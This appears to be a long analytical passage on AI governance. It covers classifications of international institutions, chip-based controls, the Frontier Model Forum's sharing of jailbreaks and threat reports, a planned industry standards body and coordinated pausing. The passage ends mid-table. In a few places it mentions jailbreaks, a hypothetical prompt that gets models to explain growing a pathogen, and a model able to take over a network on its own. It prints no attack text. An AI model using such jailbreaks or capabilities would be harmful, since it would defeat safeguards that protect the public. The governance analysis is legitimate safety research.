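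Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl narrowed the term "orchestration" in *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015). They ask whether a governing body acts on its targets directly or through an intermediary, and whether it has hard control over the party it deals with.

| | Hard control | Support and persuasion only |
|---|---|---|
| Acts directly | Hierarchy | Collaboration |
| Acts through an intermediary | Delegation | Orchestration |

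Under delegation, the governing body grants authority to an agent and can take it back. For example, the American aviation regulator let Boeing check the 737 MAX. Under orchestration, the governing body instead has to find an intermediary that already shares its aims and is willing to help. The United Nations Environment Programme did this when it worked with CERES, which had its own environmental principles for companies, to develop the Global Reporting Initiative's standards for social and environmental reports. The UN body could not order companies to publish such reports or CERES to write the standards.

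Under the 2015 definition, the American environmental programme would count as collaboration, since the agency dealt with the companies directly. The difference matters when something goes wrong, because a regulator can withdraw authority from a careless agent, but an orchestrator can only withdraw its support, and the intermediary may carry on without it.

Abbott and Snidal think the international system has too little orchestration, since most private schemes developed from the bottom up with little help from governments. They propose that states and international organisations support the better schemes, but expect modest results because the political weaknesses that hold back treaties also limit orchestration.

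### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) is mainly about what happens after a breach. It arranges a regulator's options in a pyramid, with persuasion at the base because the regulator should use it most often. Above it are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the licence and, at the top, its permanent loss. A mine inspector, for instance, might first explain to a manager how to fix a ventilation fault and escalate only if the manager refused. If the manager then cooperated, the inspector would move back down the pyramid.

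The reasoning resembles that of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A regulator that always punishes wastes money and antagonises companies that wanted to comply, while one that only persuades lets other companies exploit it. Severe penalties at the top of the enforcement scale make persuasion more effective, even if the regulator rarely uses them.

The pyramid depends on companies believing that the regulator will move to tougher penalties if they don't comply. A regulator that can only send a letter or close a company may never act, because closure is too drastic for most breaches. But having a full range of penalties doesn't guarantee that the pyramid will work, as the Credit Suisse case showed, particularly when the strongest penalty would also harm customers or the wider economy.

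Ayres and Braithwaite apply the same idea to whole industries. A government can start with self-regulation and move towards direct command if that fails. They call the intermediate step enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules and the regulator approves and enforces them. This form of co-regulation lets the state respond to failure without taking over all the technical work.

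### Three ways to run a network

A network without a common superior still needs someone to arrange meetings, keep records and settle disputes. Provan and Kenis, in *Modes of Network Governance* (2008), distinguish networks by who does this work: the members together, one lead organisation, or a separate administrator.

Running a network jointly works best when the members are few, trust one another and agree on their goals. Joint decisions take longer as membership grows. A lead organisation can act faster and suits a network whose members trust it more than they trust each other, but it may favour its own interests. A separate administrator can serve a larger network that needs specialist staff, but it adds bureaucracy. INPO, which American nuclear operators fund to inspect their plants, is an example of such an administrator.

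Some cases are harder to classify. Mengesha cites the US agencies that are each responsible for one sector of critical infrastructure and connect its owners and operators through standing channels for sharing information. Such an agency resembles a lead organisation, but it is also part of a government that can legislate.

### How legal is an agreement?

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) places agreements on three scales instead of using the common division into binding and non-binding. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly the rule defines what it requires. Delegation is how far the parties let a third party interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes or make further rules. An agreement can be high on one scale and low on another.

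| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, 1987 | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security, 1975 | Low | High | Low |

Whether a treaty is binding is a poor guide to how much governments must change their conduct. The two ozone agreements are both binding, but the Vienna Convention set out general duties that a government could meet without closing any factories, and the Montreal Protocol added timetables for cutting particular chemicals.

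The scales also leave out the penalty for a breach. The International Health Regulations impose what Mengesha describes as mandatory, time-limited reporting of health threats. They score high on obligation and fairly high on precision, yet the World Health Organization cannot fine a government that reports late. An agreement with a low score can still have an effect. Dissidents in the Soviet bloc used the human rights provisions of the Helsinki Final Act to criticise their governments, although the Act was not legally binding.

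### Regime complexes

Several agreements may cover the same problem. Raustiala and Victor, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), use the term "regime complex" for a set of partly overlapping institutions, none of which has authority over the others. Their case is the ownership of seeds and plant genes. The UN's food agency had treated these as a common heritage, while the Convention on Biological Diversity recognised each country's rights over the resources in its territory. World Trade Organization rules required members to protect new plant varieties as intellectual property.

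Governments in such a complex can take a dispute to the body most likely to favour them, and use a new agreement in one place to weaken an old one elsewhere. But overlap can also help, since a proposal that fails in one body may succeed in another. In *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, Gasser calls AI governance "polycentric", a related term, because it has many centres of decision and no final authority.

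Regime complexes make it harder to say who is inside an arrangement, because a company or state may be outside one body and inside two others that deal with the same subject. Private schemes overlap in a similar way. Abbott and Snidal find that schemes in five of their seven zones cover child labour in clothing factories.

### The shadow of hierarchy

Voluntary rules may work because of a credible threat of law, known as the shadow of hierarchy. Kazama traces the phrase to Scharpf's work from 1993 and 1997, which treated the shadow as a condition for successful negotiation among self-organising actors. The original cases included officials from different ministries, who bargain knowing that a superior can make the decision for them. The argument also applies to companies that bargain with a state.

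Suppose a voluntary rule would cost a company *v*, and a law would cost it *L*. The chance of a law is *q*₀ if companies do nothing and *q*₁ if they follow the voluntary rule. Following the rule pays when

*v* < (*q*₀ − *q*₁)*L*.

Suppose complying with a voluntary rule costs a company 3 (*v*) and a law would cost it 10 (*L*). If compliance cuts the chance of a law from 50% to 10%, it lowers the company's expected loss by 4, so the company complies. If compliance only cuts the chance from 20% to 10%, it lowers the expected loss by 1, so the company won't comply unless it has another reason to.

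A very likely law can also weaken companies' incentive to comply early. If the chance of legislation is 90% whatever they do, they gain nothing from early compliance except some practice. The threat has to depend on their conduct, so companies must believe both that the government will legislate if they don't comply and that it will hold back if they do.

The example so far treats the industry as one company. If there are ten equal companies, each one's compliance may reduce the chance of a law by only 4 percentage points. Complying would then cost each company 3 and save it only 0.4, so none would comply, although all ten would be better off if they all did. The threat of a general law therefore creates a free-rider problem. Solving it requires a regulator that can act against the individual companies that don't comply, or an association that can expel them.

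European carmakers ran into this difficulty. In 1998 their association promised the European Commission that the average new car would emit no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, but no carmaker had a target of its own. The industry missed the target, and in 2009 the EU passed a law with separate targets and fines for each manufacturer.

Companies may also do just enough to make a law look unnecessary. In the example, a code that exists only on paper might cost 0.5, which is 2.5 less than a real one. If legislators cannot tell the two apart, the paper code lowers the chance of a law just as much. Abbott and Snidal note that some companies have adopted largely symbolic codes to avoid regulation, including in the clothing industry, where critics exposed some of the codes as shams. Without independent checks, the threat of a law may therefore improve companies' written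 codes but change their conduct little.

Two self-regulatory schemes set up after industrial disasters had very different results. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found that members of Responsible Care improved their relative environmental performance more slowly than chemical companies outside it. They attributed this to the lack of penalties for members that fell short. INPO had more support from the state. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. In 1987 the public regulator shut the plant after discovering that operators had slept on duty. INPO then put pressure on the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

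The comparison supports the argument but can't prove it. Nuclear operators had other reasons to police one another, because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Chemical companies also faced pollution laws, so Responsible Care did not operate entirely without the state. The clearest difference between the two cases is that in the nuclear industry, a public regulator could and did close the plant that INPO had failed to change.

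Scholars also disagree about how much control governments keep. Kazama describes an early view that self-governing networks were hollowing out the state, and a later one that governments use their greater resources to make networks serve public aims. The shadow of hierarchy fits the later view better, but it is weaker between countries, where no government has authority over the others. International private schemes have to win support from companies, consumers and investors, and Abbott and Snidal consider pressure from these groups weaker and less certain than state action.

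### The objection from hybrids

Almost every real arrangement mixes these types. INPO is a private body that relies on a public regulator. *The Rise of Transnational Hybrid Authority* gives another example, European product standards, which the political scientist Michelle Egan called "a hybrid of state and non-state actors". Even the schemes at the private corners of the governance triangle are not purely private, because their members must obey national law. If every arrangement is a hybrid, critics can reasonably question the purpose of the categories.

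Abbott and Snidal contrast "Old Governance", in which a central state issues mandatory rules, with "New Governance", in which the state steers many actors through softer rules. They call both descriptions caricatures, meant to bring out the differences. Such pure types can serve as points of comparison even if they don't match real cases exactly, but they don't help describe a mixture of the two.

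A better answer is to classify the parts. Scharpf makes this case for the European Union, which scholars had tried to capture in a single label, such as federation, international organisation or network. He recommends several simpler concepts, each for some of the EU's activities. Member states may negotiate by unanimity on foreign policy, for example, and accept hierarchical direction elsewhere. Applied to two "hybrids", the five questions bring out differences that the shared label hides:

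| | European product standards | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rule? | Legislators set the basic requirements; private standards bodies write the detail | The operators, through INPO |
| What makes it binding? | Law for the requirements; the detailed standards are an accepted way to meet them | Membership and pressure from other operators |
| Who checks? | The manufacturer or an approved body, with public authorities behind them | INPO's inspectors |
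| What follows a breach? | Authorities can remove the product from the market | A poor rating and pressure on executives; the public regulator can close a plant under its own rules |
| Who is inside? | Anyone who sells the product in the EU | American nuclear operators |

Classifying by dimensions has drawbacks too. As with Garrido-Merchán's grid, the number of combinations grows quickly. Five questions with three possible answers each give 243 combinations. Scoring also requires judgement, and two researchers may disagree about what counts as high precision.

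Adding more dimensions to a classification would not show how the parts of an arrangement affect each other. A profile of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) lists the operators' own inspections and the regulator's power to close a plant, but it doesn't show that the inspections are more effective because of that power. Removing one part of an arrangement can weaken another part whose description stays the same. To detect these effects, researchers have to compare similar schemes with and without the threat of law, or follow one scheme as the threat grows or fades.

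## Which classifications have been made for AI in particular?

Researchers can rarely make such comparisons for AI, because few international AI bodies have existed long enough to study. Most AI-specific classifications therefore sort proposals for new bodies by what the body would do, how far it would centralise authority or which strategy it would serve. Some recent classifications combine several features.

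### Seven functions

In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new international bodies on AI and sorted them into seven models. They count both treaty organisations and informal groups of governments, such as the G7, as institutions.

| Model | Existing example | A proposal for AI | An objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | An observatory that records incidents and registers important systems | Governments set up the IPCC only after almost two decades of scientific assessments |
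| Political consensus and norms | G7 | A forum in a neutral country that starts with non-binding rules | Broad membership may produce only weak agreements |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | A body that certifies countries' AI rules | Standards may fall behind the technology |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | An agency that inspects systems and restricts their use | Governments may refuse such intrusive oversight |
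| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | A board that coordinates national regulators to limit instability | It may act too late once a dangerous system is in use |
| Joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | A single secure facility with a monopoly on advanced AI | It may draw safety researchers away from developers |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | A partnership that buys or builds AI for underserved countries | It may spread dangerous capabilities |

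Bodies with the same function can have very different powers. In the enforcement group, one proposed agency would approve large training runs, while another could in extreme cases ask the UN Security Council to authorise force.

A body can also make rules effective without inspecting companies itself. Trager and others propose an organisation that certifies countries. Each country would set up its own regulator to inspect companies, so companies would risk exposing fewer secrets to foreigners. Certified countries would put up trade barriers against uncertified countries and against countries that used AI from them. Because the penalty would be lost trade, the scheme would work only if the certified countries formed a market that others could not afford to lose.

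Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, and the Additional Protocol strengthened its verification powers only in 1997. A similar pace would probably be too slow for AI.

Maas and Villalobos conclude that most proposals are vague about the features a body would need in order to work. They acknowledge that governments increasingly prefer to extend existing rules or adapt existing organisations. Their seven models therefore cover the approach that governments may be least likely to take.

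### Four bodies from eight functions

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues list eight functions and ask which ones belong in the same body. Four concern the technology: safety research, expert consensus, building frontier AI and widening access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. The authors include Duncan Snidal, who helped devise the governance triangle, and employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which such rules would affect.

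Ho and colleagues propose four bodies. One, a Commission on Frontier AI, would assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, as the IPCC does for climate change. A recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, but there was far less research on advanced AI. Ho and colleagues think the commission's aim is worthwhile in most circumstances, but doubt that a commission with broad political representation could reach agreement. Less formal panels might respond faster.

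An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and might monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from self-reporting, as in the Paris Agreement on climate change, to inspections of large data centres. A small club of like-minded countries could agree on standards sooner but might find it harder to bring in others later. Ho and colleagues think such a body would be valuable if AI poses global risks and countries cannot protect themselves through technical defences alone.

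A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it. Governments could offer access as a reward for accepting safety rules. But a system that can defend a country's infrastructure may also be able to attack it. Finally, an AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. Developers might refuse that access, and companies might lose safety expertise if their researchers joined the project.

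The two functional schemes overlap heavily. Maas and Villalobos put the governance organisation under both coordination and enforcement, because it would set standards and might also check compliance with them. But none of the four bodies has emergency response as its main job. This gap is significant because the World Internet Conference found few countries with stable arrangements for reporting incidents.

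### One centre or many?

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp examine whether a function should belong to one global body or to many smaller ones. Schiff reports in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (2026) that they credit centralised regimes with political influence, economies of scale and better prospects for coordination and foresight. Centralisation can also make participation simpler because a small country, for instance, can more easily send experts to one body than to ten.

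Schiff also identifies several advantages of decentralisation. A system with many bodies is less vulnerable to a single failure, or to capture by the interests it is supposed to oversee, and it can adapt more easily to local needs. The effect on speed is less clear. A local body may update its rules sooner, but a central one can make more thorough reforms if it has the capacity and its members agree.

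Whether an arrangement counts as centralised depends on the level considered. The EU's AI Office centralises some AI regulation within Europe, but globally it is one authority among many.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, favour governing AI through many centres. They compare AI governance to the internet, where traffic can take another route if one connection fails. Their main example is a series of steps that each needed only the governments willing to take part. The White House first obtained voluntary commitments from developers. These became the basis for a G7 code of conduct in 2023, and the OECD then developed a way for companies to report on how they apply it. Dozens of governments outside the G7 have since joined a group that supports the code.

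This example shows how rules can spread, but not whether companies follow them. Having several bodies helps most when any one of them can do the job, as with research or drafting standards, and less when a single gap is enough to cause harm. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that differences between national rules may let companies seek out the most lenient country. They also argue that no broad agreement on military AI is possible until the United States and China agree, and adding more forums would not remove that obstacle. The internet is a mixed precedent because, as they note, its engineers had to add security and privacy protections later.

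### Three strategies

Bodies with the same structure may also serve opposite aims. An agency that monitors large training runs could help companies develop AI safely or help governments stop them.

Under a strategy of cooperative development, governments regulate developers and agree on common rules, so that trustworthy companies can build advanced AI and use it to defend against dangerous systems. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes control of development and tries to build advanced AI before anyone else. A global moratorium stops development of AI above a chosen level of capability until researchers can make such AI safe. States would agree to this pause, although developers could also agree on one among themselves.

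Which strategy looks best depends on two unknowns: how hard alignment is, and how soon AI will be able to do any economic or scientific task that a person can do remotely. Alignment here means making powerful AI reliable enough to protect people from misused or uncontrolled AI.

| Difficulty of alignment | Less than 5 years | 5 to 20 years | More than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
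| Moderate | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Cooperative development with closer oversight, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

If advanced AI is decades away, researchers and regulators have time to catch up, so cooperation is the best choice even if alignment is very hard. If it is only a few years away, regulators may be too slow, and a trusted leader could at least stop others from misusing it. But if nobody can control the technology, it doesn't matter who wins the race. A moratorium may also make sense when alignment is easy but advanced AI is only two or three years away, because society would have little time to prepare for misuse.

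These preferences are based on the assumptions that all three strategies are feasible, that whoever is choosing between them has no other reason to favour one, and that rivals such as China might negotiate in good faith. In practice, cooperative development is closest to what governments already do, and a moratorium would be the hardest to achieve.

No government knows which cell of the table it is in, so it also matters how easily it could change course. A government that starts with cooperation can tighten the rules until they amount to a moratorium. One that starts by racing will find it harder to win its rivals' trust later. Ending a moratorium is risky because, if chips keep improving during the pause, AI capabilities could jump when developers resume work.

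### Five dimensions and four precedents

Schiff places AI governance on five scales and compares it with other fields. The table's last column gives his assessment of where AI is heading.

| Dimension | Aviation | Climate change | Organic food | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised or decentralised? | Central standards, national enforcement | Decentralised | Largely decentralised | National or regional control, weak international rules |
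| Strong or minimal enforcement? | Strong | Minimal, with more monitoring | Inconsistent | Mixed and unsettled |
| Enduring or adaptive rules? | Mostly enduring | Adaptive | Still changing | Possibly reactive |
| Private or shared control? | Governments lead, with industry involved | Shared | Companies dominate | Companies and experts dominate |
| Targeted or broad aims? | Mainly safety | Mixed | Moderately broad | Mainly technical ethics and safety |

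His fourth precedent is open-source software, in which volunteers and companies share code and follow community norms without formal enforcement. AI companies have adopted some of its practices, such as publishing documentation about their models, but competition and trade secrecy discourage openness.

Schiff thinks international AI policy most resembles climate policy, because governments share broad goals but remain free to decide how to pursue them. He judges that scientific advisory panels have gained the most support among proposed international bodies, followed by bodies for joint research and then monitoring. That order is unsurprising, since an advisory panel requires governments to give up the least authority.

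Some organic food producers can choose a favourable auditor, and Schiff notes similar complaints about AI auditors who also consult for the companies they assess. He thinks auditing could still work if its designers prevent such conflicts of interest.

A regime's position on one scale can limit its position on another. Strong enforcement, for example, usually needs an authority that can impose penalties, so it is hard to combine with complete decentralisation. The precedents are therefore useful, because each is a combination that has existed in practice. But Schiff warns that AI changes so quickly that older technologies may offer relatively few lessons, and he presents his comparison as a forecast with many uncertainties.

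### A commons alongside market and state

Garrido-Merchán objects that most writers on AI governance consider only private control of AI resources, through property and contracts, and state regulation. A third option is a commons, in which the people who produce or depend on a resource govern it together. His categories include data cooperatives, whose members decide how others may use their pooled data, and projects such as BigScience, which produced an openly licensed language model on public supercomputers.

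Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy of AI commons covers data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. He argues that a shared dataset can be a commons even though copying it leaves the original intact, because people still have to check the data, document where it came from and pay to store it. Users who contribute nothing leave this work to others. He distinguishes a commons from open access, where anyone can take what they like and no rule governs use.

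The idea fits shared tests and datasets better than it fits frontier models. A few companies own most of the computing power needed for frontier training, and they have little reason to give users of that computing power a vote. Garrido-Merchán himself lists this bottleneck and free riding among the main obstacles. His taxonomy can help describe a group of developers that pools safety tests, but it can't explain why rivals would agree to share them.

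### Four institutions based on control of chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes four institutions that use access to advanced chips as an incentive. National regulators would supervise the training of frontier models and could stop a company that broke the rules from accumulating large numbers of chips. An International AI Agency would certify the national systems. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without certification could not import the most advanced chips. Finally, the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models in a joint project.

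These institutions are parts of one plan, not alternatives like the three strategies above. The plan combines two of those strategies, because it would set common international rules while giving the United States and its allies the lead in development.

Inspectors could check some activity remotely, for example by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to reply in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The check would not reveal the content of the chip's work to the inspector.

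The plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need huge numbers of chips from a few suppliers. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the goods under nuclear export controls have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. But Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1 million in four years. Rules that apply only to the largest runs would then miss models with today's frontier capabilities.

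Export controls have not entirely prevented rivals from competing either. Kerry and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that appeared competitive with leading American models on certain benchmarks, despite American controls on the most powerful chips. DeepSeek might still have done better without the controls.

The nuclear comparison also suggests that China could see an American-led chip agreement as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. According to a study in her review, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946 for this reason. The plan would have given an international authority control of dangerous nuclear activities. The same study argues that the NPT became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable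 and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the final phase of the joint project, by which time those adversaries may have built up their own chip supply.

### The testing institutes in three frameworks

The international network of government testing institutes fits differently into the frameworks of Maas and Villalobos, Schiff and Belfield.

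The network did not exist when Maas and Villalobos wrote their review, but their definition of an institution is broad enough to include it as an informal intergovernmental body. It mainly fits joint research, because members work together on testing. It also partly fits coordination of policy and regulation, since common methods could lead to common standards. It does not fit enforcement, because it cannot order a developer to withhold a model.

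Schiff sees the creation of national institutes as a sign that countries will keep control, even with some international coordination. On his scales, the network is decentralised, has minimal enforcement and focuses on technical questions. It also appears fairly adaptive, and he cites the rapid creation of the institutes as evidence that governments can respond quickly to new technology. The network is harder to place on the scale from private to shared control, because governments run the institutes but depend on developers for access to models.

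Belfield sees the network as an early step towards the International AI Agency. The institutes would first test frontier models and develop their network. Governments would then agree on safeguards at AI summits, and the agency would later monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres.

All three frameworks place the network well short of enforcement, but they differ on what it might become. Schiff expects governments to keep control, while Belfield hopes they will gradually accept international checks. So far the evidence favours Schiff. Belfield had relied on the summits to develop safeguards, but the American and British governments criticised the commitments made at the 2025 summit in Paris. The network also dropped "safety" from its name, which is weak evidence of a shift towards a research role. Belfield's view would gain support if a government made chip exports depend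 on another member's test results.

Each framework also leaves something out. The seven functions describe what the network does but not who controls it. Schiff's scales describe control and enforcement, but a research network and a standards committee could score the same on them. Belfield's plan has no category for a network that remains useful without ever becoming a regulator. The plan does cover a developer that refuses oversight, but it gives governments, not the network, the power to stop that developer from accumulating the chips it needs for frontier training.

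### Relations among companies

These frameworks say much more about governments than about how rival companies deal with one another.

| Framework | How companies appear | Relations among companies |
|---|---|---|
| Maas and Villalobos | In passing examples of voluntary codes | Outside the definition of an institution |
| Ho and colleagues | As partners and suppliers of models | No separate category |
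| Cihon, Maas and Kemp, as Schiff describes them | As interests that might capture a regulator | Not part of the trade-offs |
| The three strategies | As developers that governments regulate, take over or stop | Only as a race |
| Schiff | As leaders of AI governance | Examples, but no separate dimension |
| Garrido-Merchán | As owners or possible members of a commons | Possible where they pool a resource |
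| Belfield | As regulated firms and partners in a joint project | Replaced by public rules and joint development |
| Kerry and colleagues | As part of a wider network | Included, without an account of how rivals bargain |

Maas and Villalobos use a definition that excludes agreements among companies. They mention cartels as a type of institution for future research, but their example is the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, whose members are states. Schiff discusses industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies lead, but his scale from private to shared control measures how much power companies have compared with everyone else. Five developers that test one another's models would therefore be near the private end, along with five that race to release theirs.

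The nuclear precedents may help explain the omission. A framework modelled on treaties between nuclear powers naturally begins with states and leaves each state to control companies. Several critics in Hatz's review object that private organisations play a much larger part in AI research than they did in nuclear development.

Kerry and colleagues come closest to covering developers and states together. They treat company groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, and the government institutes as parts of the same effort to test models. But they don't explain what keeps rivals in such a group when one could gain by leaving. Abbott and Snidal's governance triangle at least has a zone for schemes that firms run alone.

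## How do rival developers agree on safety among themselves?

Rival developers agree on some safety matters much more readily than on others. Six of them already exchange warnings about attacks on their models, and three are planning a common standards body. Researchers have also proposed that all developers pause if one of them finds a dangerous capability. Agreements to restrict what a company may build or release are harder to enforce than agreements to exchange information, and more likely to break competition law.

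### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as a non-profit that works on frontier safety and security. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum still had these six members in June 2026, according to its executive director's testimony to a committee of the US Congress (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, was not a member, and neither was any Chinese developer.

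The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists three conditions for membership. A company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, have a record of safety work, and intend to contribute. Each of the six board members works for a different member company. The Forum had operating revenue of only $3 million in the 2025 financial year, but it also manages a separate $12 million research fund, which developers and philanthropists pay for. One grant from the fund produced a 322-question test of whether a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses.

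The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share safety information in March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the three categories it covers. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, or ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate frontier models. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons.

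The agreement also limits what a company may do with a rival's information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, including improving evaluations, strengthening safeguards and planning responses to incidents. A company may therefore use a rival's warning to fix its own model, but not to make the model more attractive to customers.

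The Forum tested this kind of exchange while preparing the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats, the Forum helped notify researchers doing similar work at other companies. Suppose a Microsoft researcher finds a prompt that makes many models explain how to grow a pathogen. Microsoft could send the prompt through the Forum's confidential channel to safety teams at the other five companies, who could try it on their own models and fix any that failed. Outsiders can't tell how soon Microsoft should send the warning or whether every member would get it. A comment in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement is not public, so any means of enforcing it are also unknown.

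A developer loses little by sharing a jailbreak and can expect useful warnings in return. Sharing a new capability is harder because it may show rivals what is possible and how far ahead the developer is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared the information the agreement covers, but its examples are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, not new capabilities. It doesn't give the number of warnings or describe any flaw that a member fixed because of one.

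Members share voluntarily, and nothing the Forum has published gives it power to make a company disclose a finding, fix a model or delay a launch. The agreement also doesn't replace reports to governments. The Forum argues that companies will share less with one another if doing so triggers a legal duty to report. That is plausible, but without such a duty, six companies may know about a danger that no regulator has heard of. Companies outside the Forum may not hear of it either. Hugging Face is not a member, so it would not have received a warning about OpenAI's agents that stayed inside the Forum. The Forum plans to extend sharing beyond its members, starting with other frontier developers.

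### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three had begun talks before Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly called for slower development on 12 September. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

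The model for the plan is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules of conduct, registers brokers and examines firms' records. It can fine, suspend or expel its members, whose fees help pay for this work. Under federal law, nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public regulator, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

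Without this government backing, FINRA would have much less power. A brokerage that disliked an investigation could resign and keep trading, whereas now it would generally have to leave the business. The SEC also provides some protection against members writing rules to suit themselves and against unfair treatment by FINRA. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. FINRA is therefore an example of co-regulation, as defined earlier, although it is often called a self-regulatory body.

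The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that that version of the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the White House. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. If that is right, the government is encouraging the scheme without giving it legal force. But the account relies on unnamed people and doesn't show that the White House has threatened to legislate if the companies fail.

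The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A news aggregator claimed in October that it had already launched, but this may be wrong, because only weeks earlier the working group was still considering candidates for chief executive and had not contacted some of them.

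The planned body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, decide how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The companies may need those auditors before the body is ready. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies, including these three, have promised the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026.

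In September, some members of the working group wanted to add to the tests that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already runs, but they had not agreed on how to divide the work. The companies had not decided who could join, and the reports do not describe any enforcement powers.

| | Frontier Model Forum's agreement | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rule? | The six member companies | FINRA, usually with SEC approval | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first |
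| What makes it binding? | A voluntary agreement; full terms not public | Federal law | Not settled |
| Who checks? | Not public | FINRA's examiners, with the SEC above them | Accredited auditors, and possibly its own testers |
| What follows a breach? | Not public | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Not settled |
| Who is inside? | The six members | Nearly all firms that trade securities for the American public | Not settled; Meta and many open-model developers probably outside at first |

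The Forum's agreement and the planned authority are cooperative arrangements, while FINRA is mainly hierarchical. If failing an audit has no consequences, the authority may turn out like Responsible Care, the chemical industry scheme whose members improved more slowly than companies outside it. But commercial pressure can enforce a private standard without a statute. If insurers, large customers or government buyers refused models without a certificate, a developer that left the scheme would lose sales.

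### Coordinated pausing

Neither the Forum nor the published plans for the Standards Authority would oblige one developer to stop because of what another had found. Alaga and Schuett proposed such a scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development, and does so again after each new failure.
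3. Other developers receive a warning and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put adequate precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Suppose a developer finds that its model can take over a company's network without human help. The developer might stop training more capable versions, and rivals might stop training models of similar ability. They could all continue to sell older models and work on safeguards.

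Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing, which differ in what makes developers pause. Some answers in the table, especially those about breaches, depend on the terms of the contract or law.

| | Voluntary pause | Pausing agreement | Shared auditor | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
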